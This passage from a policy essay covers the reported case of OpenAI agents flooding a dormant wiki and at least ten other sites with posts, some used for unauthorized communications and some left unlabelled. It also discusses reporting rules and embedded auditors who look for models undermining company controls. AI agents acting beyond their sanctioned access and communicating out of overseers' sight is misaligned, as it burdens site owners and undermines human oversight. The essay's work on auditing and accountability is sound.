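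Nobody outside the company knows how many sites the agents used. Six separate investigations each found more than ten other sites (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). One researcher counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23, though Reuters could not check every claim. The investigators matched usernames, unusual strings of text and obscure research questions across sites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made nearly 30 edits (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Volunteers had not traced most of the newly found sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

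Existing reporting rules don't cover this kind of harm well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious security breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of these categories. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Such reports go to officials, so the people who run an affected site may never hear of them.

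Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him, although the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. He blamed the people and organisations behind the agents, not the AI. A reporting framework should require a company to notify the affected site and offer to help with the clean-up.

### Who should do the auditing

Operators should check their own logs first, because they can correct a fault the same day. But an operator has little reason to publicise its failures, and a forum's moderators can see only their side of an exchange. Von Arx and her colleagues uncovered the wiki case from outside the company. After they published their report, volunteers began looking for similar posts elsewhere, and one of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the report's data to his own AI agent to guide its search. It would be unfair to rely on volunteers,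 since the time they spend tracing agents is another burden on people outside the company.

An outside auditor with access to a company's records could answer many of the questions that the volunteers couldn't. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. It added that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

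Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months and examining models during training, testing and internal use. They will look for attempts to undermine the company's controls, so this assessment is the most likely to detect another case like the wiki.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can read models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and test runs. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If agents running on an unreleased model filled another wiki,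 Transluce could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the wiki's owner.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

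Auditors with generous access may still be unable to give a full public account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals.

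That reason would seldom apply to an audit of posts, because a competitor learns almost nothing useful from knowing that a company's agents posted 300 questions and left the label off 12 of them. Companies could agree in advance to let assessors publish the five measures in full and list the sites where unapproved posts appeared. None of the published terms mentions agents' posts on public forums, so the companies and assessors would have to add a provision for them.

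A harder problem is who chooses the auditor. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. An auditor that refuses payment, as Transluce does, still depends on the company for access. A law could remove that dependence by giving auditors a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

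Such audits would be far too expensive for someone like Balić, who runs one agent overnight. For small operators, forums could make keeping a simple log a condition of registering an agent. If a moderator questioned a post, the operator would have a week to provide the log entry for the run that produced it, with private details removed. If the operator didn't, the forum could close the account.
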